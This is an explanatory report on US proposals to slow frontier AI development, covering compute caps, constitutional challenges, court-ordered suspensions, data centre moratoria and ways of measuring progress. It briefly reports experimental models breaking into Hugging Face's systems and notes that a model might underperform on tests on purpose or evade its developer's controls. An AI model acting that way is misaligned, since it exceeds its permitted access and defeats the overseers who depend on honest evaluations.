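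Companies can't escape a federal cap by moving to another state, so the usual objection to one is that China would catch up. Suppose American developers are eight months ahead of their Chinese rivals, and a federal cap halves the American pace. After a year the Americans have made six months' worth of progress and the Chinese twelve, so the lead is down to two months. After two years the Chinese are four months ahead. The gap would close more slowly if Chinese developers relied partly on copying American methods, because they would have fewer new ones to copy.

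A lead in AI is valuable if the main threat is a hostile government with better AI, but if the main threat is that developers lose control of their own models, the leader would just face that problem first. Josh Becker and Steven Adler blame the race between American companies for skipped safety checks. A law could ease that race, but it would not slow a developer in Beijing. The US government could offer to cap its own developers in return for a Chinese cap, but California could not, because the Constitution bars states from making treaties.

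The competition argument is therefore much stronger against a long cap that other countries don't match than against a pause of a few months. Under SB 27, California's emergency services office could loosen the limits at a quarterly review if foreign rivals were catching up. But the office has no foreign intelligence service, so it might not know that they were.

### Whether training compute measures danger

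Legislators worry about what a model can do, but a cap on the computing power used in training limits that less as algorithms improve. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a dangerous capability that takes four times the legal limit to train today could be trained within the limit in about sixteen months.

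Developers can also get more out of a model after training by letting it work on a problem for longer and check its own reasoning, or by running thousands of copies on different parts of a task. This takes a lot of computing power, but none of it adds to the training total.

Daniel King, a research fellow at FAI, finds the same weakness in the July version of the FRONTIER Act. The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and lets an official raise that threshold but not lower it. If a developer found a way to train an equally capable model with less compute, the model could fall outside the law. King would let the official move the threshold in either direction and would also cover any model that scores high enough on tests of dangerous capabilities.

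King's proposal works well for deciding which finished models to audit, but it is less useful for a cap because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. Computing power is one of the few things officials can check before training starts, since the company has to reserve the chips in advance.

SB 27 would avoid part of the problem if its share cap turns out to cover all AI research and development. The cap would then include companies' experiments to find better algorithms, and probably the computing power for AI models that do research. AI companies have proposed other yardsticks.

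A sixteen-month delay would not keep a capability out of reach permanently, but it could be very valuable if the purpose of a cap is to give safety researchers more time. The proxy argument is most convincing against a cap that legislators set once and never update.

### Whether a state may limit AI research

The US Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between states. Courts infer from this that states may not interfere with that commerce too much, a rule called the *dormant commerce clause*. Courts nearly always strike down a state law that favours local businesses over outsiders. Under the Supreme Court's 1970 decision in *Pike v. Bruce Church*, they strike down a law that treats both alike only if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits.

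A company could argue that SB 27 fails this test. The training run might take place in Texas and produce a model for customers in all fifty states, so a California cap would delay the product for the whole country. People outside California would share the benefit of avoiding a disaster, but they would have had no say in the law.

California has a good reply in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). The state had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very tight confinement, although nearly all the affected farms were elsewhere. The Supreme Court upheld the ban 5–4, and all nine justices agreed that a state law is not invalid merely because it has large effects outside the state.

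However, the pork law regulated sales inside California. A limit on what a company does with its chips in Texas is easier to attack, though a company with its headquarters in California could hardly claim to have no connection with the state. Six justices also kept the balancing test from *Pike*, under which courts consider whether a state could have achieved the same benefit with less interference. According to Data Governance Signal, SB 27 requires a review of less burdensome options, which should therefore help the state in court.

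The First Amendment's protection of speech may also apply. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that it covers computer source code. A developer could argue that training a model is research and expression, and that a state may not limit general research because it fears what people might learn. California would reply that a compute cap applies regardless of the model's subject matter. Courts usually uphold such neutral rules if they serve an important purpose and don't restrict much more speech than necessary.

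SB 27's monthly reporting requirement might be as open to legal challenge as its cap. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they moderated hate speech and misinformation. But courts are more lenient when a state requires companies to disclose plain facts, and how a company divides its computing power is closer to a plain fact than how it defines hate speech.

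No state has enacted a compute cap, so these arguments remain untested. They give California legislators a reason to draft carefully, but they are less able to justify the lack of a vote in Congress, because the dormant commerce clause restrains only states and the First Amendment argument against a neutral cap is the weaker of the two.

### Whether society can adapt instead

Another objection is that governments should regulate how AI is used, whereas a cap restricts how it is trained. Governments make electricity safe through wiring codes and appliance standards, without limiting research on generators. They could similarly regulate AI through rules for the hospitals, banks and laboratories that use it. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet.

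In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organizations change. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that don't depend on keeping such models out of the wrong hands. They consider resilience the most neglected of these defences. It could mean repairing vulnerable software faster, or preparing hospitals to keep treating patients when their computers fail.

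Kapoor and colleagues criticize people who treat slower progress in capabilities as the main way to keep society safe. They also object to protecting existing arrangements for their own sake, citing resistance to self-driving cars. But they accept that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time. Someone could therefore agree with most of their argument against relying on a slowdown and still vote for a temporary cap.

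Rules on use would miss some of the dangers that worry SB 27's supporters. When OpenAI's experimental models broke into Hugging Face's systems, the company was still testing them, so a rule on how customers use them would not have applied. Resilience might have helped, because better-protected systems are harder to break into.

The disagreement also depends on how soon AI can automate AI research. Mowshowitz endorses SB 27 because he thinks recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. If that is right, a company's models could become far more capable before hospitals or banks had changed anything. Tests by Kapoor and colleagues suggest slower progress. They had AI agents attempt open-ended research, and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. But they also find that AI is improving rapidly on tasks where success is easy to check. Much AI research involves such tasks,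 since a company can measure whether a new method makes training cheaper. Agents could therefore speed up AI development considerably before they can write a good paper.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the 2025 essay, argues that governance is urgent because superintelligent AI would bring such great changes. It also suggests that the essay is popular because people would like it to be true, but even if that is so, it is not evidence that the essay is wrong.

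Resilience takes time to build, so there is reason to combine it with slower development. In early December 2026, the National Security Agency warned that AI could make some forms of encryption vulnerable, The San Francisco Focal reports. Banks, phone makers and governments need years to replace their encryption, and they would be safer if AI's ability to break it grew more slowly in the meantime.

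### Stopping only an imminently dangerous model

One position between a cap and no limit is that government should be able to stop a model only when disaster is close. King defends it in an article supporting the FRONTIER Act. Under the July version of the bill, independent organizations would assess the largest developers every six months, and the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development or deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Otherwise, developers would be free to innovate within their own safety frameworks. King thinks technical standards written into a statute would soon go out of date, and prefers to leave technical judgements to specialists.

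Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has proposed a narrower power. Politico obtained a confidential draft bill in October 2026, and a spokesperson confirmed that it represented the company's proposals, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Under the draft, the government could block a model's release or use only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

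The figures resemble those in California's SB 53, where they only help define the risks a company must plan for. In Anthropic's draft, they set the level of danger the government must prove before it can stop a model.

Under a draft bill tied to Anthropic, the Commerce Department would have to take its evidence to a federal judge in Washington, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The 37-page text would let the court suspend a model for an initial 45 days, according to Rijo's *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (2026). The table compares the draft with the July version of the FRONTIER Act.

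| | FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can suspend a model | Secretary of Commerce | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Outside assessments | Every six months, for the largest developers | Every 180 days |
| Who may assess | Organizations licensed by the Commerce Department | Evaluators who register and certify themselves |
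| Suspension by states on grounds of catastrophic risk | Not specifically barred | Barred |

The draft has a lower compute threshold than the FRONTIER Act, and Hashim prefers the draft's provisions on security, failures to contain a model and automated AI research. But the draft would make it much harder for the government to act. The court would decide every question without deferring to the Commerce Department or the evaluators, and it would have to weigh the harm a suspension would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups sponsoring SB 27, objects that the draft doesn't require the court to weigh the harm of not ordering a suspension.

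Calvin also thinks the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order against a frontier model. Today a state attorney general can try to use general consumer or business law, and state legislators can create new powers. Under the draft, states could no longer suspend a model because of catastrophic risk, and no federal body except the Commerce Department could seek a suspension. The draft would close the existing routes in exchange for a power that the government could rarely use, though it is hard to say how much protection the public would lose, because those routes are uncertain.

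The word "imminent" would exclude many serious risks. Suppose a model can teach an amateur to make a biological weapon, but nobody is known to be trying. SB 1047's ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models could have applied to that model. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to convince a judge that a catastrophe was close, which might be impossible until somebody started making the weapon. The word also fits self-improvement poorly, because each model might be safe enough on its own while helping to build a more dangerous successor.

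A serious argument for involving a court is that an official who can stop any model could use the power to punish a company that has annoyed the president. Hashim, who is very critical of the draft, sees it as the work of a company that a "capricious executive branch" has already targeted. A legislature could guard against this abuse without such a demanding test, for example by letting officials suspend a model for a few days while a judge reviews their reasons.

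Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic agreed to change the draft. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, conceded that the language overriding state laws was "not precise enough", according to Hashim. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other criticisms.

Even a strong stop power would not change the general pace of development. The California Assembly's Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, in its analysis of SB 1047, called a ban on using models in extreme cases "the bare minimum" that Californians should expect from the industry. A legislator can therefore support a stop power as a first safeguard while still wanting a cap, or because they think it makes a cap unnecessary.

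### Opposing a law without opposing a slowdown

Some critics of a compute cap would welcome slower AI development by other means. One way to identify them is to ask whether their objection would still apply if all American developers agreed to slow down voluntarily.

| Objection | Voluntary slowdown | Federal cap | State cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development would move to other states | No | No | Yes |
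| China would catch up | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training compute is a poor measure of danger | Only if companies use it | Yes | Yes |
| The rule burdens interstate commerce | No | No | Yes |
| The rule restricts speech | No | Possibly | Possibly |
| Resilience deserves more attention | Partly | Partly | Partly |

House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected a moratorium but not a voluntary slowdown. Someone who opposed a moratorium only because of China should have been just as worried about a voluntary slowdown, which would give Chinese developers the same chance to catch up.

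The business groups that fought SB 1047 mixed the two kinds of objection. *Floor Alert* (2024), from a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce, called for a national approach and noted that many coalition members had signed voluntary commitments with the White House. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called the bill premature and said it would duplicate federal work. It also warned that the bill would stifle American advances in AI, an objection that applies to any slowing of development.

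Opposition to SB 1047 also came from outside industry. The critics listed by CalChamber (2024) included a senior House Democrat and academics from seven University of California campuses, the University of Southern California and Stanford.

Trade groups' opposition is weak evidence about caps in particular, because several of them also opposed disclosure requirements. According to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed SB 53, and three other business groups opposed it unless legislators amended it. Anthropic supported the bill.

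No trade association is known to have taken a public position on SB 27 or SB 11 by 8 December 2026, the day after legislators introduced them. News coverage quotes no Californian legislator speaking against either bill. The groups that opposed SB 53 will probably oppose SB 27, but they had had little time to read it.

The OpenAI employee "roon" has raised the most specific doubt so far, about fractional compute caps. According to Mowshowitz, roon supports other provisions of SB 27, so this is an objection to one method of slowing down. Mowshowitz would not have endorsed such a bill a year earlier because he feared officials would carry it out badly or too aggressively. He changed his mind because he now considers the situation urgent, but he still expects "some very good objections" to the bill's key provisions.

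He also expects critics to say that the bill favours the biggest companies, a common complaint about AI regulation. He answers that SB 27's meaningful restrictions apply only to frontier developers, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would be at a disadvantage, while smaller competitors could keep using all their chips for research.

SB 11 has attracted much less comment, although its pause would be simpler and possibly stricter. Mowshowitz left it out of his review because he could cover only so many bills.

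## Would legislators vote for a pause? The data centre votes

AI companies need large data centres, the buildings full of computers where they train and run their models. In 2026 majorities in the Maine and New York legislatures voted to stop new ones for a year or more. These votes meet neither the narrow nor the broad test, but they come closest to showing how legislators would vote on a pause.

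### Maine's LD 307

Representative Melanie Sachs, a Democrat who chairs the Maine legislature's energy committee, sponsored LD 307, a bill to ban new data centres with loads of at least 20 megawatts until 1 November 2027 (Bloomberg Government, *Maine Lawmakers Pass First-in-Nation Data Center Moratorium*, 2026). Twenty megawatts is roughly what 16,000 American homes use on average. The bill would also have created a council to advise the state on data centres.

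The House passed the bill 83–66 on 8 April 2026 and, after an amendment, 79–62 on 14 April, according to LegiScan's *ME LD307*. The Senate passed it 21–13 the same day, as recorded in the Maine Senate's *Roll Call #955* (2026). Governor Janet Mills, also a Democrat, vetoed the bill ten days later.

On 29 April the House voted 72–65 in favour of overriding the veto, but an override needed two thirds of those voting, or 92 votes, according to the Maine House of Representatives' *Roll Call No. 828V* (2026). It would still have failed if the 13 members who did not vote had supported it.

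The Senate probably never voted on the veto, although Kail, in *Maine Legislature fails to reverse Janet Mills’ veto of data center ban*, reports a Senate vote of "20-11 to sustain". That could mean that 20 senators supported the veto, or that 20 opposed it and fell one short of two thirds. LegiScan lists no such vote and shows the bill dying as soon as the House had voted. Under Maine's constitution, a vetoed bill returns first to the chamber where it began, which for LD 307 was the House, and the other chamber votes only if the first one overrides the veto. The 20–11 count may belong to another bill.

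Governor Mills called a moratorium "appropriate" in a veto letter quoted in Budion's *Gov. Mills vetoes landmark data center ban* (2026), but wanted an exemption for a $550 million data centre planned at a closed paper mill in the town of Jay. Mills would have signed the bill with that exemption.

### New York's bill and Governor Hochul's order

New York legislators moved much faster. Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced the Responsible Data Center Development Act on 2 June 2026, and both chambers passed it on 4 June. It would stop the state's environmental department for one year from issuing new permits for large data centres. Assembly Speaker Carl Heastie called it a compromise with advocates who had wanted a three-year ban, according to WAMC's *New York to adopt nation-first moratorium on data centers* (2026).

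The Assembly passed the bill 102–39, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Best Law Firms reports the Senate vote as 44–16, while TechInformed's *New York may temporarily freeze new large data centers* reports it as 43–17. Newsday describes the voting as largely along party lines, though the cosponsors included a Republican, Anil Beephan Jr., according to PRIA's *Enacts the responsible data center development act*.

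Overriding a veto in New York takes the votes of two thirds of all the members of each chamber, or 100 in the Assembly and 42 in the Senate. On either Senate count, the bill passed with enough votes to override a veto if nobody changed sides, but New York legislators rarely override vetoes.

Governor Kathy Hochul neither signed nor vetoed the bill that summer. On 14 July she issued Executive Order 62, a narrower pause that took effect immediately. A member of the governor's staff called the bill complicated and said an order was the fastest way to act while talks with legislators continued, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York just pressed pause on large data center permitting* (2026).

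| | The legislature's bill | Hochul's order |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Passed 4 June 2026; unsigned on 2 December | In force since 14 July 2026 |
| Smallest site covered | 20 megawatts | 50 megawatts |
| What stops | New state environmental permits | State environmental permits that officials have discretion to refuse |
| Length | One year | Until the state finishes an environmental study, expected to take about a year |
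| Main exemptions | Permit renewals and projects already under construction | Permit applications complete by 14 July; sites mainly for manufacturing, medicine, education or some research |
| Other rules | Separate electricity and water rates, benefits for host communities, labour standards | Guidance for towns that negotiate with developers |

The order has no fixed end date, although MeriTalk's *New York pauses new hyperscale data centers for up to one year* describes it as lasting up to a year. It does not affect local permits, so a project that needs only a town's approval can go ahead. More than 130 data centres already operate in New York and can continue.

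On 2 December the bill had not yet reached Hochul's desk, according to *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (Dalban, 2026). New York legislators often wait months before formally sending a bill to the governor. The only statewide pause in force at that point came from the governor, and the stricter one that legislators had voted for had no legal effect.

### Other states, Congress and local ballots

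Legislators in 15 states had introduced data centre moratorium bills by mid-July 2026, as Long and Webb report in *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* (2026). Only the Maine and New York bills had passed. Most state legislatures adjourn by summer, but a few, such as Pennsylvania's and Michigan's, meet for most of the year and could have voted since.

In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for a nationwide pause on data centre construction. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, endorsed a federal moratorium in June, but Long and Webb found that the idea had not gained wide support among congressional Democrats. News coverage reports no vote on the bill. The energy package that the Senate voted to advance in November dealt with who pays for data centres' power, not with a pause.

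Local governments have gone much further. Bangor, Maine, adopted a six-month moratorium the day before the legislature passed LD 307, and Tulsa, Oklahoma, adopted a nine-month one in March, according to Bloomberg Government. On 3 November voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres. *Voters Reject Data Centers In 40 Of 41 Ballot Measures* (Williams, 2026) reports that they rejected or restricted development in 40. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that only one town voted in favour.

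The local results probably overstate national opposition, because such measures tend to reach the ballot where a data centre has already caused a dispute. The results still give legislators a reason to think that voting to pause construction is politically safe.

### What members said they were voting on

Supporters in both states talked mostly about electricity, water and the environment. In the Maine House, Representative Daniel Ankeles warned of damage to electricity bills, the grid and fresh water, according to Budion (2026), in *Despite initial support, Legislature fails to override Mills’ veto*. Sachs told members that the bill was "not about being anti-development" and that a project that might shift costs to ratepayers should first have to prove its case. Under the bill, an advisory council would have been responsible for protecting ratepayers, keeping the grid reliable, limiting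 environmental damage and enabling "appropriately sited" development. The last of these tasks suggests that the bill was not intended to reduce AI.

New York's sponsors gave similar reasons. Gonzalez cited utility bills, the grid and environmental resources (New York State Senate, *NYS Senator Kristen Gonzalez Omnibus Data Centers Bill*, 2026). Didi Barrett, the Assembly sponsor, told members that constituents were worried and confused about data centres (French, *New York lawmakers pass first-in-nation data center moratorium*, 2026). Hochul's order gives the cost of upgrading the grid as its reason. By May 2026, companies had asked to connect data centres needing nearly 12 gigawatts, equal to about 600 sites of 20 megawatts, though they often request more connections than they use.

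The order's exemptions fit these reasons rather than an attempt to slow AI research. According to MeriTalk, they cover Empire AI, a consortium that provides computing power for AI research in New York.

It was opponents who talked about AI. Billy Bob Faulkingham, a Republican in the Maine House, defended data centres as infrastructure for AI and national security, and warned that America's enemies would keep building them. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, objected to a federal moratorium, saying it would "hand AI over to China".

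Sanders is the clearest exception among supporters. He told Politico that "maybe we better slow the process up" to understand AI's effects on jobs, privacy and children's mental health, as well as existential threats. The New York State Assembly's *A11560 Summary* also lists Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act and asked AI companies in September to slow down, as a cosponsor. He may have had AI safety in mind, but the bill is about permits and electricity rates, so cosponsoring it doesn't show that he did.

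Journalists quote only a few speakers from debates that can last hours, so other members may have raised AI safety without being quoted. But if it had been a main argument for either bill, the sponsors would probably have put it in their press releases.

### How much AI training fits in 20 megawatts

The data centre bills set their limits in megawatts, while the frontier AI laws use FLOP. Converting between the two units shows how much AI development a halt on new data centres could prevent.

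If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, a 20-megawatt site can run about 14,300 chips. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the site performs about 5.7 × 10¹⁸ per second. At that rate, it reaches 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California's SB 53, after about 17.5 million seconds, or just over 200 days.

These assumptions suit Nvidia's H100, a chip announced in 2022. Its peak speed is about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Chips spend some of their time waiting for data, so 40% of the peak is a reasonable estimate for a well-managed training run. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which AI companies began to install in large numbers in 2025, have a peak of about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. For these, the table uses 2 kilowatts per chip and the same 40%.

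| | H100 | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Power per chip, with its share of other equipment | 1.4 kilowatts | 2 kilowatts |
| Useful operations per second per chip | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Chips in a 20-megawatt site | 14,300 | 10,000 |
| Time to 10²⁶ FLOP at 20 megawatts | 203 days | 116 days |
| Time to 10²⁶ FLOP at 50 megawatts | 81 days | 46 days |

These times assume that the whole site works on a single training run without interruptions. The run would take longer if some of the chips were serving customers. It would take less time with chips newer than Blackwell or with 8-bit arithmetic, which can nearly double a chip's speed.

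A company could therefore train a model large enough to fall under SB 53 in about four months at a site just under Maine's limit, or in about six and a half weeks at one just under Hochul's. Limiting a site's power restricts how fast a company can train there, but not the total computation it can use, because it can train for longer. The company can also divide a run between several smaller sites, or replace old chips in an existing data centre. Switching from H100s to Blackwell chips provides about 1.75 times as much computation from the same 20 megawatts.

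The limits would matter much more for larger models. A training run of 10²⁸ FLOP, a hundred times SB 53's threshold, would take about 230 days with Blackwell chips at a one-gigawatt site and almost 32 years at a 20-megawatt site. Companies would eventually struggle to keep increasing the size of their models if every state stopped large new sites, but they could build elsewhere if only Maine did. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, said LD 307 would send investment to neighbouring states.

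### Whether these majorities would vote for a pause on AI

The data centre votes are good evidence against the idea that frontier AI has not had a vote because legislators will not halt anything AI companies want. Industry groups warned of lost jobs and investment, but majorities in four chambers still voted for a pause. It helped that powerful members supported the pauses, since members who control the agenda can speed up a popular pause as well as hold one back. Sachs chaired the committee that handled LD 307, and Heastie led the chamber that passed New York's bill two days after its introduction.

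The votes are much weaker evidence of legislators' views on AI itself. Suppose a company cancelled a data centre in Maine and built an identical one in Ohio. That would protect Maine's electricity bills and water, which would resolve most of the concerns Sachs and Ankeles raised. But it would do almost nothing for a legislator who wanted to slow AI, because the company could train the same model in Ohio.

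A pause on training could therefore lose many of the members who voted for these bills. People living near a data centre can hear the cooling fans and may pay more for electricity, but a training run in another state gives them no such reason to complain to their representative. Opponents like Gottheimer, who worry about China, would have at least as much reason to vote against a pause on training.

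But some members who opposed the data centre bills might find a pause on training easier to accept. It would not directly cancel construction jobs in their districts, and Mills's objection about Jay would not apply. Few legislators outside California represent places where many people work at frontier AI companies. Nobody has asked these members about a training pause, so it is hard to guess how many of them would vote for one.

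A vote on the federal moratorium would be more informative than either state's vote. Members would have to consider its effect on American AI as a whole, and Sanders has already defended it as a way to slow AI down. Even then, a member who cared only about electricity prices could vote yes. A vote to remove or keep an exemption for AI research would separate the two motives better.

Texas may be the next large state to consider a pause. During the campaign, Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa called for a moratorium until the legislature could meet and pass restrictions (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). The legislature convenes in January 2027. Texas has far more large data centre projects than Maine, so a halt there would cost AI companies more, and Texas legislators would find it harder to treat the vote as purely local.

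## How far current law is from a deliberate slowdown

If a state halts new data centres, AI companies can still train larger models elsewhere. Researchers, employees of AI companies, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI are among those who have published several plans to slow AI development itself. The plans differ on how far to slow down, but most depend on the same few things, which a law would have to provide.

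### Plans to pace the frontier

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to create the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

A week later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argued that the government could already make American companies slow down, with little setup time. They work at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and they call their proposals tentative. They offer four options, starting with the simplest:

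1. A temporary pause on improving frontier models, including models that companies use only internally.
2. Minimum shares of computing power, for example 70% for serving customers and 25% for safety research.
3. A time lag, so that a company could use a model for AI research only if the model had finished training perhaps nine months earlier.
4. A ceiling on risk, enforced by outside assessors.

The second option would leave 5% of a company's computing power for everything else, including training its next model. Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from research that makes models more capable, so Lifland and colleagues would require the company to publish all the code and results from its safety share, with limited exceptions, and have auditors check that it did. The company would have little reason to hide valuable research there, because its rivals could read it.

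Lifland and colleagues consider the fourth option the best in principle but the hardest to carry out. Their example of a ceiling is a 1% existential risk per month. A company that stayed at that limit for a year would run about an 11% risk in total, and three such companies would together run about a 30% risk if their risks were independent. A regulator would need to choose the ceiling carefully, and assessors would have to estimate the risk by judgement.

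The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligence, has proposed much stricter limits. Its 2025 draft international agreement would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require developers to declare and get approval for runs above 10²² FLOP, according to Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*. The threshold in California's SB 53 is 100 times as high as MIRI's ban, and crossing it only triggers paperwork. The ban would have ruled out all the roughly eighteen models that CSIS counted above 10²⁵ FLOP in May 2026.

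Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to slow AI development without stopping it. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that governments then seek a global arrangement. A November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but set out five principles for legislation. One is a waiting period before a company can use a much more capable model to improve the next one. Another, according to the newsletter writer Parekh (2026) in *AI*, would block companies from training or deploying models whose safety and security had not kept up with their capabilities.

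Amodei's principles go well beyond the draft bill that Anthropic was circulating in October, which would have let a court suspend a model only if catastrophe was imminent. But the principles are an outline, while the draft was written in statutory language.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposes a slowdown that would apply only to companies that cross certain thresholds. The government would decide which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set the thresholds for them. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move computing power and staff to other work, such as serving customers and developing applications.

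### What a law would need

These plans imply six requirements for a law that slows development on purpose:

1. *A measurable limit.* Companies and officials need to know when a company has reached it.
2. *A duty to stop there.* Without one, the limit is only a reporting threshold.
3. *Verification.* Someone outside the company has to check its figures.
4. *An authority that can adjust the limit.* Chips and algorithms improve faster than legislatures normally act.
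5. *Penalties larger than the gain from breaking the limit.* Otherwise a company can treat them as a cost of doing business.
6. *Coverage of rival developers.* A company that slows down alone may just lose its place to another.

Verifying computing power looks feasible. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists computing power, both its amount and its allocation, as something outsiders can check now or soon. Few companies have enough to train frontier models, so inspectors would have few sites to visit. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports three measurements, including how the company allocates its own computing power, and the company plans to let outside evaluators monitor all three.

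Checking how a company allocates its computing power is harder than checking the total, because the same chips can run the same model for a customer or for the company's researchers. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the effects of using more computing power to run models depend on whether companies use it to serve customers or for training within the lab. An inspector who counted only chips or operations would miss the difference. For this reason, Lifland and colleagues would give auditors extensive access inside companies, and Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any promise to slow down, comparing them to the supervisors who work inside some banks.

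Better verification also allows smaller penalties. Suppose that breaking a limit would earn a company $500 million. If officials had a 25% chance of catching it, the penalty would have to exceed $2 billion to make the violation unprofitable on average. With a 90% chance, about $556 million would be enough. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation would be too small even if officials caught every offender. A court order to stop a training run would instead take away the gain itself.

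Companies could also have to pay for harm they cause. Amodei wants to preserve this liability even for companies that comply with AI legislation (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). But a lawsuit for damages normally comes after the harm, and a company that expects to avoid an accident may not slow down for fear of being sued.

Competition is a particular problem for voluntary plans. Anthropic has said that a pause would require all the leading labs to take part and a credible way to show that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Amodei notes that some useful coordination between companies is legally difficult and would need government support. A federal law could bind all American developers without requiring them to negotiate with each other. It could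 not bind Chinese developers, though Lifland and colleagues argue that it would slow them too, because the American models available to copy or steal would be less capable.

### Choosing a yardstick

Legislators who want a limit must decide what to measure. The proposals use four main yardsticks.

| Yardstick | When a company knows where it stands | What can escape the limit | Who would use it |
|---|---|---|---|
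| Training FLOP | Before training | Better algorithms; longer reasoning after training | MIRI |
| Share of computing power | Before and during research | Growth in the company's total | Lifland and colleagues; SB 27 |
| Tested capability | After training, or at checkpoints during it | Skills that the tests miss | Lifland and colleagues, to adjust other limits |
| Perplexity | During the first stage of training | Gains from later stages | OpenAI |

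Training FLOP is the easiest measure to use in advance, because a company can calculate it from the size of the model and the amount of data. LawAI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using it as an updatable filter that triggers closer scrutiny. A ban at a fixed number of FLOP would need a more reliable measure of capability. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* points out that companies get different amounts of capability from the same computing power at different stages of training. Two models with the same total FLOP can therefore differ widely in capability.

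Tests measure capability directly. Lifland and colleagues suggest the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and would keep some of the tests private so that companies could not train for them. But a model that recognizes a test might do badly on purpose. A regulator who relied only on tests also might not learn that a company had passed the limit until after the dangerous model was finished.

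OpenAI prefers *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely word fragments. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the *loss*. A lower loss means better prediction.

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of its models' loss on its own unpublished code, which it keeps out of the training data. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems. If these losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. Small differences in loss can therefore matter a great deal.

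Under Pachocki's plan, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models' behaviour well enough. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman set out the broader aim in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

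Perplexity has one clear advantage over FLOP because it reflects gains in training efficiency. If a company finds a more efficient way to train, its model will reach a lower perplexity with the same computing power, and a limit on perplexity will still apply. For this reason, a METR researcher quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considers perplexity much better than computing power alone, though not necessarily the right measure for pacing.

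Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes shared measures and calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first stage of training. But loss does not reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good answers. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, had almost the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index because of work developers did after pretraining.

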